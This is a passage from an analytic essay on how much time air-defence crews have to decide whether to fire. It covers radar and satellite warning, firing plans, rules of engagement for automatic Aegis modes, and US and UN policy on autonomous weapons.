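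Forecasts of when the satellites will be useful differ by years. Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years* gives 2028 as the delivery date for the full constellation, whereas CNAS does not expect even the initial capability until the 2030s. CNAS also sees a problem with delay, because a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view. The data are therefore only as fresh as the last pass, and transmission can add several minutes.

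A three-minute delay would still leave the base-case crew 17 minutes against the subsonic missile. It would take more than half of their time against the Mach 3 missile, which would fly 184 km during the delay. Satellites with that delay could warn a ship but not guide its interceptors. However, CNAS is arguing for more aircraft, and it describes what the satellites can do now. A large constellation with fast links between the satellites would shorten both delays.

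Older warning satellites don't help the ship much, because they look for the heat of a rocket launch, and a subsonic cruise missile's small jet engine is far cooler. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of its 1970s design before the new warning system is in place.

### What it costs to see farther

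The most thorough public comparison is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021), which examined radars at five heights for defending the United States itself against cruise missiles. Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) lists the heights and how many radars at each height an unbroken perimeter around the 48 contiguous states would need.

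The heights and numbers in the table come from CBO. The distances come from the horizon formula for a missile at 300 feet, and the times are how long a missile at the base-case speed would take to cover those distances.

| Radar carried by | Height | Horizon | Time to reach the radar | Needed for the perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers or high ground | 700 ft | 100 km | 6 min | 150 sites |
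| Tethered aerostats | 10,000 ft | 267 km | 15 min | 50 sites, 75 aerostats |
| Crewed radar aircraft | 30,000 ft | 433 km | 25 min | 31 positions, 124 aircraft |
| High-altitude drones | 60,000 ft | 597 km | 34 min | 23 positions, 64 aircraft |
| Satellites | About 600 miles | Over 3,000 km | The whole flight, in principle | 78 satellites |

Keeping one crewed aircraft in position around the clock takes four aircraft, because the other three are flying to or from the position, refuelling or under repair. Britain ordered five E-7s for about $2 billion, according to *“Homeland Cruise Missile Defense” Panel 1*, a 2022 discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At that price, the four aircraft needed in the base case would cost roughly $1.6 billion, before fuel, crews and maintenance. A carrier group already has E-2Ds, each of which can serve many ships at once, but a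 frigate on its own has to rely on an aircraft from elsewhere.

CBO estimates that the cheapest complete defences, with interceptors and fighters as well as radars, would cost $75 billion to $180 billion to buy and run for 20 years. The most expensive would cost about $465 billion. (CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion for a national shield, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports, also covers ballistic and hypersonic missiles, so it is not a newer price for the same thing.)

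CBO also warns that the time gained may not be enough. American airspace is full of civil aircraft, so the defence would have to establish that an object is a missile before firing at it. Any delay in doing so would seriously weaken the defence. One way to identify the object is to send a fighter to look. Suppose the pilot needs five minutes to take off and then flies 150 km at about the speed of sound, which takes about seven more. That leaves less than three of the 15 minutes that an aerostat provides for the decision and the shot.

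The CSIS group objected to much of this design. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force pilot who worked on it, described an alternative that protects a few important areas, each with 19 networked radar towers. An ordinary ground radar can detect a low-flying missile only within about 40 km, but the towers pass the track from one to the next across an area 500 km wide. They would track a missile flying to the centre for almost 15 minutes. Cameras on the towers would help identify it, which would often make the fighter unnecessary.

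Over land, a defender can gain time with either many low radars or a few high ones. Farther out, over-the-horizon radars would add hours of warning by bouncing their signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. These radars are too imprecise to guide an interceptor but accurate enough to prompt a search.

Breaking Defense reports that CSIS puts the cost at $32.7 billion over 20 years. Much of the saving comes from leaving most of the country undefended, so the two estimates mainly show that the cost of gaining decision time depends on how much one tries to protect. Wes Rumbaugh, who did the costing, also warned that the estimate depends on being able to put many of the radars on existing masts. The towers need land, so a ship at sea has to use aircraft, satellites or other ships instead.

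### How the extra minutes disappear

A raised radar that is absent for an hour gives no warning in that hour, and the base-case crew is back to 57 seconds or 2. Aircraft need maintenance and balloons come down in storms. Even CBO's unbroken perimeter leaves a gap of another kind, since an enemy could launch from a ship close to the coast or from just across a border, as Sherman (2021), in *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'*, points out. The missile would then start its flight inside most of the distance that the radars were meant to watch. (An enemy can also attack the radar aircraft.)

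The data link can also fail, as the Gettysburg's did on the evening the ship shot down an American jet. Even when the link works, the crew may not act on the warning, as the attack on the Stark showed.

Sometimes the system works as intended, but the minutes gained are not used for deciding. Zinger and Krill justify interception beyond the horizon by the time it allows for additional engagements, and don't mention time for a person to think. This use is sensible, because a second shot can save the ship. But in the base case, firing early enough to intercept at 100 km reduces the decision time against a Mach 3 missile from 5½ minutes to 2¼. If the system fires automatically as soon as it has a track and the target is within reach, the operator can only veto the shot, and a better radar only makes the shot happen farther away.

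The same radar also gives the crew more tracks to judge. A ship's radar can already detect an airliner at cruising height from more than 400 km away, but the aircraft's radar adds the low-flying helicopters and light planes that the horizon used to hide, over an area almost 180 times as large. If the crew has to sort through fifty tracks in 20 minutes, it has 24 seconds for each. Software can dismiss most of them, and CNAS recommends using more artificial intelligence to do so. The crew then has time to examine the rest, provided the software has not dismissed the wrong ones and the firing procedure lets the crew use the time.

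## Gaining time through layers, distance and protection

A ship without a radar aircraft overhead can still lengthen its decision time by carrying a second weapon for closer range, staying farther from the enemy's launchers, or protecting itself so that a late shot does less harm. But crews can easily use the time gained for extra shots, particularly in a layered defence, which combines several weapons with different ranges.

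### What a second shot costs

The 57 seconds in the base case assume that the ship fires once, as late as it can. Most captains would want the chance to fire again. In shoot-look-shoot, the ship fires, checks the result, and fires again only if the threat has survived. Suppose the check takes 5 seconds and a second interceptor stands ready to leave at once. The timeline then has to run backwards from the last useful launch:

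1. The second interceptor must leave about 72 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon.
2. The first must therefore meet the missile by 67 seconds, when the missile is 8.1 km away.
3. It needs 9 seconds to fly that far, so it has to leave at 58 seconds.
4. Subtracting 15 seconds for the equipment leaves a decision time of about 43 seconds.

Keeping the option of a second shot shortens the time for the first decision by 14 seconds. Each extra second spent checking whether the first shot hit would shorten it by about 1.3 seconds more, because the first interceptor also has to fly farther out. Against the Mach 3 missile, a ship with only its own radar can't use shoot-look-shoot, because it would have to launch the first interceptor 6 seconds before the missile came over the horizon. If a radar aircraft can guide the interceptors, keeping the option of a second shot takes only about 22 seconds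 out of 5½ minutes.

A crew can keep all 57 seconds by firing several interceptors together at the last moment, but it will use more of them. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, by Atkinson and Kress of the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives formulas for this trade-off. They assume that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others. The table applies their formulas to the base case, with up to three interceptors for each missile and their pessimistic hit probability of 70%. In every row, the missile has a 2.7% chance of getting through.

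| Firing plan | Time for the first decision | Interceptors used on average | Missiles that a stock of 100 can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at once | 57 s | 3 | 33 |
| One, then two if it misses | 43 s | 1.6 | 62 |
| One at a time | 25 s | 1.4 | 72 |

The first check saves 1.4 interceptors and takes 14 seconds. A second check saves only 0.2 more and takes another 18 seconds, so it is not worthwhile for a defender who values decision time. Atkinson and Kress find the same pattern in the use of interceptors. They suggest that a defender should invest in radar and command systems that allow one check, but that paying for more checks might not be worthwhile. They also prove that the larger salvo should come last, because the ship usually won't have to fire it.

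They put the price of an interceptor at $2 million to $10 million, so the extra 14 seconds cost roughly $3 million to $14 million for each incoming missile, which is little compared with the price of a destroyer or an airliner. The limited stock of interceptors is a stronger objection. Atkinson, Kress and Salmeron-Medrano (2021), in *VLS Missile Mix, Firing Policy, and Deterrence Against Red Salvos*, point out that a ship with no defensive missiles left must sail for several days to reload. In a short war it might miss the rest of the fighting, according to *Fighting DMO, Pt. 4*, an article from the naval affairs forum CIMSEC. If there are more incoming missiles than interceptors, firing one interceptor at a time destroys the most missiles, about 70 for every 100 interceptors, compared with about 45 when firing in pairs.

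Armed forces do not always choose the method that saves interceptors. Summers (2017), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions*, writes that the US Army's policy at the time was to fire two interceptors before checking the result. Summers, an Army major, judged that this policy would not make the best use of interceptor stocks once the Army had networked its defences.

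Assuming that interceptors hit or miss independently overstates the benefit of a salvo, because all three may miss if the radar has misplaced the target. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) therefore treats the chance of detecting, tracking and classifying a warhead separately from the interceptor's chance of hitting it. Extra interceptors improve only the chance of a hit. If the target is actually an airliner, a salvo of three is almost certain to destroy it, whereas a single shot might miss and leave a moment to stop before firing again.

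### When to hold the outer shot

An inner weapon provides a second chance without bringing the first decision forward. Suppose the base-case ship also has a short-range interceptor that is just as fast but can meet the missile as close as 2 km. The crew uses its full 57 seconds, and the outer interceptor reaches the missile at 5 km. After a 5-second check, the inner interceptor can still leave with about 3 seconds to spare. Alternatively, the crew can give up the outer shot, take 71 seconds to decide and rely on the inner weapon alone. (The Mach 3 missile covers the last 5 km in less time than the check takes, so against it the inner weapon has to fire without waiting for the result.)

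Whether those 14 seconds are worth a lost shot depends on how sure the crew already is that the object is a missile. Suppose each weapon hits 70% of the time. If the object is a missile, giving up the outer shot raises its chance of getting through from 9% to 30%. If it is a friendly aircraft, firing both weapons in turn would destroy it 91% of the time. Assume, generously, that 14 more seconds would let the crew identify the object with certainty. If a hit on the ship and the loss of the aircraft are equally bad, the crew should wait unless it is more than about 81% sure that the object is a missile. If a hit on the ship is ten times as bad, the crew should fire once it is about 30% sure. With weapons that hit 90% of the time, these thresholds rise to 92% and 52%, because a better inner weapon makes waiting safer.

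No officer can do this calculation during an attack, and the probabilities are guesses. But a commander can work out beforehand when the crew should hold its outer shot. Waiting makes most sense when friendly or civil aircraft are nearby, the ship has plenty of interceptors, and the extra seconds are likely to bring new evidence. It makes least sense against a large raid, because an inner weapon that can stop one missile may not stop several.

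The time gained by holding a shot also depends on the distance between layers. Waiting until the missile is at 2 km instead of firing at 5 km gains only seconds. If a radar aircraft can guide interceptors out to 100 km, holding the outermost shot gains about 7 minutes against the subsonic missile and more than 3 minutes against the Mach 3 one. The long-range shot is therefore usually the best one to give up for more time to decide.

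The published models barely cover this choice. Atkinson and colleagues assume that a ship fires each salvo as early as possible, and leave a "waiting" action (for example, 10 seconds) for later research. They recommend creating more firing opportunities through earlier detection, faster damage assessment and faster interceptors. Each of these would also give a crew more time to think, but their model counts only the interceptors saved.

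### Destroying an interceptor in flight

On 23 July 2018 Israel fired David's Sling, the middle layer of its missile defences, in combat for the first time, at two Syrian ballistic missiles. The missiles were in the air for about a minute and a half. The army calculated that they would land in Israel and waited until the last moment to fire, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF defends failed attempt to down Syrian missiles* (2018). After the launch, a new calculation showed that one would fall in Syria, and it landed a kilometre short of the border.

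The newspaper writes that the army then redirected one interceptor away from the missile. Molenda (2018), in *Israel Fires David’s Sling in Combat for First Time*, reports instead that both interceptors were ordered to self-destruct. One did, and the other reportedly came down in Syria. The army also blamed technical faults for the failure to hit anything, so the case is not a clear example of a successful abort. It still shows that evidence can change between launch and interception, even when a crew has waited as long as it dared before firing.

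In the base case, being able to abort an interceptor in flight can restore the decision time lost to shoot-look-shoot. The crew orders the first shot after 43 seconds, the launch takes 5 seconds and the flight takes 9. If the crew could destroy the interceptor until just before impact, it would have about 57 seconds in total to decide, the same as if it had planned only one shot. In practice it would have less, because someone has to notice the mistake and order the abort, and the signal has to reach the interceptor.

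Not every interceptor allows this, and the method varies. Patriot allows it, and the SM-3, a US Navy interceptor for ballistic missiles, can destroy itself. Switching off the ship's radar beam should make an SM-2 lose its target, but it would not stop an SM-6 that is already using its own transmitter. After the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets, Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the ship had switched off the second missile's guidance.

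The wording of an order to stop firing also matters. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), "hold fire" means stop firing and destroy the missiles in flight. "Cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in the air continue to their targets. An officer who uses the more familiar "cease fire" may save a second aircraft without stopping the missile already heading for the first. The Gettysburg case suggests there can be time to give the right order. Marine Corps Times reports that the first jet's crew saw the missile reach the top of its climb and turn towards them, exchanged a few words and ejected before it hit.

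Aborting an interceptor in flight can also be a mistake. In a June 2017 test, an SM-3 destroyed itself after a sailor marked the target, a ballistic missile, as friendly. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) attributes this explanation to the Missile Defense Agency, whose review was still under way. In a real attack, the same error would have let the warhead through. Debris is another danger when an interceptor is destroyed over land. Ynetnews' *Morning sirens triggered by IDF destruction of own David's Sling interceptor* reports that the Israeli army feared fragments would fall on Israeli communities. Crews might also fire more readily if they think they can abort the interceptor after launch.

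### Keeping a distance

Standoff distance, the distance between a ship and the places an enemy can attack it from, adds warning time only if a sensor detects the launch. If one does, moving the ship from 60 km to 150 km from the launcher increases the warning time for the subsonic missile from about 207 seconds to about 517. The table gives the decision time left after the usual deductions.

| Sensor and missile | Launcher 60 km away | Launcher 150 km away |
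|---|---|---|
| Sensor that detects the launch, subsonic | 169 s | 479 s |
| Sensor that detects the launch, Mach 3 | 33 s | 122 s |
| Ship's radar only, subsonic | 57 s | 57 s |
| Ship's radar only, Mach 3 | 2 s | 2 s |

The extra 90 km give no extra warning time to a ship with only its own radar, because the radar horizon stays the same. Distance still helps the ship because, at 30 knots, it can move 8 km while a subsonic missile flies 150 km. The attacker therefore needs a missile that can search for its target or receive updates in flight.

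The military objection to relying on distance is that warships have to go where their missions require. The Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, is only about 30 km wide at its narrowest. The crew of a ship in the middle would have about 14 seconds to decide how to respond to a subsonic missile fired from the nearer shore, and no time to decide against a Mach 3 missile. A ship escorting merchant vessels through the strait can't choose a safer distance. A city can't move, though its defenders can put radars and batteries farther forward.

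In the 1980s the US Navy planned to gain distance by destroying Soviet bombers before they could fire their long-range anti-ship missiles. It called this the outer air battle. A bomber is larger and easier to detect than a sea-skimming missile, and destroying it before it fires removes all the missiles it carries. Fighters able to engage a bomber over the 300 km before its launch point would have 20 minutes to do so if it flew at 250 metres a second.

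Emch describes how this became harder as the Soviet Union introduced faster bombers and longer-range missiles, because the Navy had to find the aircraft farther out. After a series of high-level studies in the early 1980s, the Navy decided to develop a new air-to-air missile for its fighters and a longer-range version of the ship-launched Standard Missile. The ship-launched missile was still being built and tested in 1990.

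The plan suited a war in which any Soviet bomber approaching the fleet was a target. In peacetime, it would require commanders to decide earlier and on weaker evidence, because the aircraft would not yet have fired and might never do so. To stop the Iraqi jet before it fired, the Stark would have had to shoot first at an aircraft from a country that was not an enemy.

Since 2023, American ships in the Red Sea have given up distance to carry out their missions. A ship has to be near a missile's path to intercept it. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) recounts that the destroyer USS Carney fought for ten hours on 19 October 2023, when the Houthis launched an attack on Israel. A carrier has more freedom to stay back because its aircraft can fly far inland, yet the Harry S. Truman also came within missile range. Task & Purpose reports that one of its jets fell overboard partly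 because the crew communicated poorly while the ship was manoeuvring to avoid a ballistic missile. These accounts don't give the ships' distances from the launchers, so they can't show how much more warning the ships would have had farther away.

The Truman's aircraft also attacked Houthi forces ashore, much as the outer air battle plan called for attacking bombers. Such attacks can force launchers farther away without the ship having to move. Atkinson and Kress illustrate this with an attacker who can fire 18 missiles on average from far away but fewer from close range, where the defender finds the launchers more easily. With a 70% hit probability, the attacker does better from far away if moving closer would cut the number to 6. If moving closer would cut it only to 12, firing from close range is often better, because the defender then has just one chance to shoot. To gain much distance,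 the defender therefore has to make close launches very dangerous.

### Making a late shot less dangerous

A crew can risk waiting longer if a missile that gets past the interceptors is less likely to hit, or does less damage when it does. Decoys and jamming are particularly useful because a crew can use them before it is sure what is approaching. If it is an airliner, chaff will not harm the passengers. HMS Sheffield's crew could have fired chaff on Glasgow's warning, without identifying anything.

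In the example with two weapons, suppose that decoys divert half of the missiles that the interceptors miss. Waiting, and so giving up the outer shot, then raises the chance of a hit by 10.5 percentage points instead of 21. In Atkinson and Kress's model, decoys and jamming are also practically unlimited and do not use up interceptors. However, the crew may not notice that they have worked. A missile that has lost its target can look dangerous for some time, and the ship may waste an interceptor on it. Chaff and jamming can also throw the ship's own interceptors off course.

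Grant and Montoya (2020), in *Air and Missile Defense*, expect future jammers on several ships and aircraft, precisely coordinated with decoys, to defeat even the most sophisticated missile seekers. They were writing for a laboratory that develops such defences. Decoys and jamming of this kind do not protect a runway or a power station from a missile that steers to fixed coordinates.

The defender can strengthen a fixed target. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* puts the cost of a mesh or rigid cover against small drones at less than $400,000. A layered defence of a whole base, with radars, jammers and interceptors, would cost about $74 million plus $5 million a year. The cover protects only a small place such as a hangar or bunker, storms can damage it, and several drones together can break through. It would do little against a large missile. Armour adds weight to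 a ship, but it could allow interceptions at 2 km instead of 5 km, which gains 14 seconds in the base case.

Dispersal limits what a single hit can destroy. A missile that gets through might destroy most of 24 aircraft parked on one airfield, but it can reach only six if they are spread evenly over four. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* lists dispersion among the basic methods for surviving an air attack, but notes that convoys still bunch up at choke points. Four airfields also need four sets of fuel, guards and defences. In CBO's estimates, costs rise in proportion to the number of sites, so equipping four bases against small drones would cost almost $300 million.

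Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that forces need such protection because no air defence stops everything. In October 2023, for example, American troops at al-Asad air base in Iraq shot down one of two attacking drones, but the other got through and injured several people. They also want sensors to detect drones early enough for troops to take shelter while the defenders respond. Troops can take shelter before anyone identifies the drone, and a false alarm interrupts their work for a few minutes.

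### Closing the airspace

Closing an area to civil flights gives a crew fewer aircraft to identify, though it doesn't lengthen the timeline. Suppose a battery sees 50 unidentified tracks in a day, one of them hostile. If the closure removes 45 harmless ones, the chance that a given track is hostile rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, and the crew has on average ten times as long for each track. Closure also takes most airliners out of danger, and Iran had left its airspace open on the night its forces shot down Flight 752.

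Closing airspace may put the aircraft that remain in greater danger, because a crew that believes the sky is empty has less reason to look for an innocent explanation for what it detects. Some of the Gettysburg's crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. A closure therefore has to include military flights, at least by giving them routes and times that every battery knows. The Army manual recommends airspace control to reduce friendly fire where many aircraft share the sky.

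Governments may hesitate to close their airspace because a closure strands passengers, cuts off air freight and may reveal that an attack is imminent. A closure is easiest to justify in a long war. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights on the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Iran would have had to decide within hours, before it knew whether the United States would retaliate. A navy at sea usually lacks the authority to close the airspace. It can warn airlines to stay away from international waters, but it still has to expect an airliner to fly through.

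## Deciding in advance through rules of engagement

The base-case crew has 2 seconds to judge a Mach 3 missile, but the captain may have had the whole previous evening to consider whether anything friendly could fly that fast and that low from that stretch of coast. If nothing could, the captain can approve firing in advance. In a pre-authorised engagement, a commander sets the conditions, and the crew or the computer fires when a track meets them, without a new decision on each target. This doesn't lengthen the timeline, but it lets the commander make the judgement earlier, when there is time for it but nobody can see the target yet.

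Delegation also moves judgement, but from a senior commander to someone closer to the fighting. A pilot with delegated authority still has to look at the aircraft ahead and decide, whereas nobody has to do so once a captain has activated an automatic rule.

### What an Aegis captain can set

Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes four Aegis settings. In Manual, an operator controls each engagement directly. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit a track and the operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the steps, but a person must still act before a missile leaves. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at any track that fits an active doctrine statement, and the crew can only stop it. Singer (2009), in *Wired for War*, gives a different list (Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty), so it is safer to classify a mode by who must do what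 before a missile can leave the ship than by its name.

Because doctrine statements sort tracks by speed, position and type, a captain can automate the response to one kind of threat and still require approval for the rest. In the base case, it makes sense to divide threats by speed. A captain who automates every response because some missiles fly at Mach 3 also gives up more than half of the 57 seconds available against slower ones.

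### Weapons control orders

Ground-based air defences use a simpler instrument. American and NATO commanders give their batteries one of three weapons control orders:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at tracks that the crew has positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at anything that the crew has not positively identified as friendly.

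The orders "tight" and "free" differ in how crews treat an unidentified track. An aircraft whose IFF has failed is fairly safe under "tight" but a legitimate target under "free". Changing the order therefore changes how much evidence a crew needs before firing, and so how much of its decision time it must spend gathering that evidence.

All three orders leave a crew the right to defend itself, so a cautious order does little to protect an aircraft that the crew has mistaken for an incoming weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the captain of the Vincennes both fired in what they believed was self-defence.

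American forces usually keep the authority to engage aircraft at a higher headquarters and delegate the authority to engage ballistic missiles to the local crew, because missiles leave less time. That is reasonable, but it means the computer's classification of a target also affects who decides whether to fire. If the software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, the decision passes from a headquarters that may know where the friendly aircraft are to a crew that may not.

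Delegation also has to cover crews that cannot reach their headquarters, as happened to the operator who shot down Flight 752. An order that requires permission to fire should state what the crew may do when nobody answers, or the crew will have to decide in the last seconds.

### Nuclear weapons for air defence

For similar reasons, American presidents delegated authority to use far more dangerous weapons. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defence, and he signed a broader authorisation in May 1957. These weapons included the Genie, an unguided nuclear-armed rocket that American fighters would have fired at Soviet bombers. Lyndon Johnson approved updated instructions in 1964.

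Declassified papers, which the National Security Archive in Washington began to publish in 1998, record two reasons for giving commanders this authority. They could use it only when there was too little time to get a decision from the president, and the government expected that an attack might cut communications.

The speed of the bombers explains only part of this. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of Arctic radars that began operating in 1957, stood about 2,200 km north of most of the American border. A bomber flying at 800 km an hour would have needed almost three hours to cover that distance. Bombers coming in over the sea or below the radar would have given less warning. But much of the shortage of time came from having to reach one man and pass his answer to many pilots, possibly after the first bombs had fallen.

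Defenders of automatic fire often find this precedent useful, and it shows that a government can decide in advance about the use of its most destructive weapons. It is weaker support for removing the person who fires the weapon, because Eisenhower delegated to commanders, and a pilot still had to find the bomber and fire the rocket.

### One rule in full

The example rule below is for the base-case ship, which is escorting merchant vessels past a hostile coast to the east. The captain approves it at 22:00, after checking the night's flight plans. The ship may fire automatically at a track that meets every condition.

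| Limit | Content |
|---|---|
| Target type | Below 30 m, faster than 250 m/s, on a course that passes within 2 km of the ship, no IFF reply in any mode |
| Area | The quarter of the compass facing the coast, out to 28 km |
| Duration | 02:00 to 06:00, with no automatic renewal |
| Number | Four tracks, after which an operator must approve each shot |
| Preconditions | No friendly flights planned below 300 m in the area; IFF equipment and data link pass an automatic test every minute |
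| Supervision | One officer with no other task, who can order "hold fire" |
| Cancellation | By the captain or that officer at any moment; by the computer as soon as either test fails |

A Mach 3 missile that crosses the horizon at 03:10 meets an interceptor 5.8 km from the ship. The supervising officer has about 11 seconds to stop the engagement.

This rule would have spared Flight 655, which was above 11,000 feet and flying at under 200 metres a second. It might have helped on the Gettysburg, because the ship would have gone back to requiring human approval after a failed IFF test. It could not protect against a fault like the Tornado's, which was in the aircraft. A friendly jet returning fast and very low with a failed IFF would meet every condition except the one on flight plans, which the computer does not check.

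The rule does not cover a missile that approaches high and dives, a drone flying at 50 metres a second, a fifth missile, or anything coming from the seaward side. The crew must approve each shot against these threats in whatever time the threat allows.

### Ten friends and ten missiles

A rule can classify almost every track correctly and still be wrong about half the tracks it flags as hostile. Suppose a ship tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles. If its rule flags all the missiles and only 0.1% of the friendly aircraft, it flags 10 missiles and 10 friendly aircraft.

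In general, the share of flagged tracks that are hostile is

Hs / (Hs + Fe)

where H and F are the numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, s is the share of hostile tracks that the rule matches, and e is the share of friendly tracks that it matches by mistake. When F is a thousand times as large as H, even a tiny e matters as much as s.

At the same error rate, 41 friendly aircraft would have been wrongly flagged over Iraq in 2003, if each of the 41,000 coalition sorties counts as one track. Patriot shot down two, or about 0.005% of sorties.

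The next table varies the rule. It uses assumed values for the share of missiles that each narrower rule matches. In the last two rows, the missiles come in two raids of five on different days, and the captain activates the original rule only when an attack seems likely.

| Rule | Friends flagged | Missiles flagged | Missiles outside the rule | Share of flagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
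| Original, 0.1% errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Narrower, 0.01% errors | 1 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Very narrow, 0.001% errors | 0.1 | 7 | 3 | 99% |
| Original, active on both attack days | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 98% |
| Original, but the first raid is a surprise | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 98% |

The first narrowing of the rule looks worthwhile, since it spares nine friendly aircraft and leaves one more missile to the crew. The second spares 0.9 of an aircraft on average and leaves two more missiles, so it makes sense only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than twice as bad as handling a missile by the slower procedure. How bad the slower procedure is depends on the missile. A crew has 57 seconds to approve a shot at one subsonic missile, or about 11 seconds each if five arrive together, so it still has a good chance of stopping a subsonic missile that falls outside the rule. A Mach 3 missile outside the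 rule will probably get past the interceptors.

Switching between peacetime and attack settings seems better still, because it removes nearly all false matches without narrowing the criteria. Its weakness is a surprise first raid, like the attack on the Stark.

The switch also protects friendly aircraft less well than the table suggests. They behave strangely on days when the enemy attacks, because they return damaged or short of fuel, by unplanned routes, and sometimes with broken equipment. The Gettysburg's crew made their mistake on a night when the enemy was attacking. If the error rate rises to 1% on attack days, the rule flags two friendly aircraft instead of 0.2.

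Limiting the area and duration in which the rule applies reduces the number of friendly tracks it covers. With 100 friendly tracks a day, spread evenly across time and bearing, only about four would fall within a quarter of the compass during four hours. At an error rate of 0.1%, the ship would wrongly flag one friendly aircraft in about 240 nights. If 30 ships used such a rule every night, this would happen about once every eight nights across the group, even though the risk might seem acceptable to each captain.

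### Is an earlier approval a decision about this target?

When the ship fires at 03:10, did the captain decide at 22:00 to shoot at that object?

A War on the Rocks article on myths about autonomous weapons argues that people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. It says that talk of a "loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. For example, a crew that launches a homing torpedo may have no further say in what it hits, but people still regard the launch as the crew's decision. The captain's approval also meets Klein's definition of a decision, since the captain could have withheld it. It is probably a better decision than anyone could make in 2 seconds, because the captain had the charts, the flight plans and time to ask other people.

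The objection to deciding in advance is that the captain approved a description and has never seen the object. Between 22:00 and 03:10 a helicopter may divert into the area, a truce may begin, or a damaged fighter may take the shortest way home. A captain can write conditions only for changes that somebody anticipated. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a critical review of American policy, notes that the policy's own list of possible causes of failure includes spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

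Having a person decide at the last moment does not remove this danger. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make every lethal decision in close ground combat because soldiers have to infer intent from context, with software flagging contradictions in the evidence. But Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. That is reasonable for a lone sea-skimming missile far from land, but too optimistic for the airspace over the Persian Gulf or around an aircraft carrier, where crews have repeatedly misidentified aircraft.

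Defenders of earlier approval can argue that a short duration leaves less time for circumstances to change, and that someone can cancel the rule if circumstances do change. These safeguards help, but the rule may not be cancelled in time. The officer in the example has 11 seconds, and the one on the Gettysburg let almost five minutes pass.

How much a change of circumstances matters depends on the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that missiles, tanks and warships are different because they are military by nature, so they are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. For air defence, the objection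 from changed circumstances is therefore weaker than it is for most weapons, and the danger of misidentification is greater.

One practical test is to ask the captain what fact, learned at the last moment, would make them refuse to fire. If the rule checks for that fact, or if somebody on watch would know it and could stop the shot in time, the earlier approval largely substitutes for a decision about this target. The original rule in the table fails this test because the captain would never have agreed to shoot at half the tracks it selects.

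### American policy on time-critical attacks

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. There seems to have been no public revision since. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Aegis in Auto-Special fits that definition, no matter how carefully the captain wrote the rule.

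The directive does not forbid such weapons, but with some exemptions it requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the armed forces develop or field it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, although a four-star general said in 2021 that a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against people.

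An exemption in the Department of Defense's earlier wording allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they did not select people as targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the weapons may now engage only materiel, meaning equipment. The exemption also covers networked defence of crewed platforms and the defence of deployed drones and robotic vehicles.

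The exemption does not define "time-critical" in seconds. An official could apply the term to the 2 seconds of the base case or to the 57, without having to show that a radar aircraft or a different position would have given the crew more time. Limiting the targets to materiel has the same weakness as the exemption in ARI's five-second proposal, because a computer that mistakes a jet for a missile would still classify its target as materiel.

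Supervision is the main safeguard left at the moment of firing. In the example, the supervision is one officer with 11 seconds, so the quality of the rule matters more than the officer's presence.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. From 2024 to 2026, the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems drafted possible elements of an agreement.

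The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, counts a weapon as autonomous if it identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters. A ship's automatic mode therefore still meets the definition when someone has approved its rule beforehand, though the draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. The draft also requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Ways to ensure this include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and the draft also asks for a means of deactivating the weapon in time. On this approach, a captain can exercise human control by writing a narrow rule, even though the weapon that applies it is autonomous.

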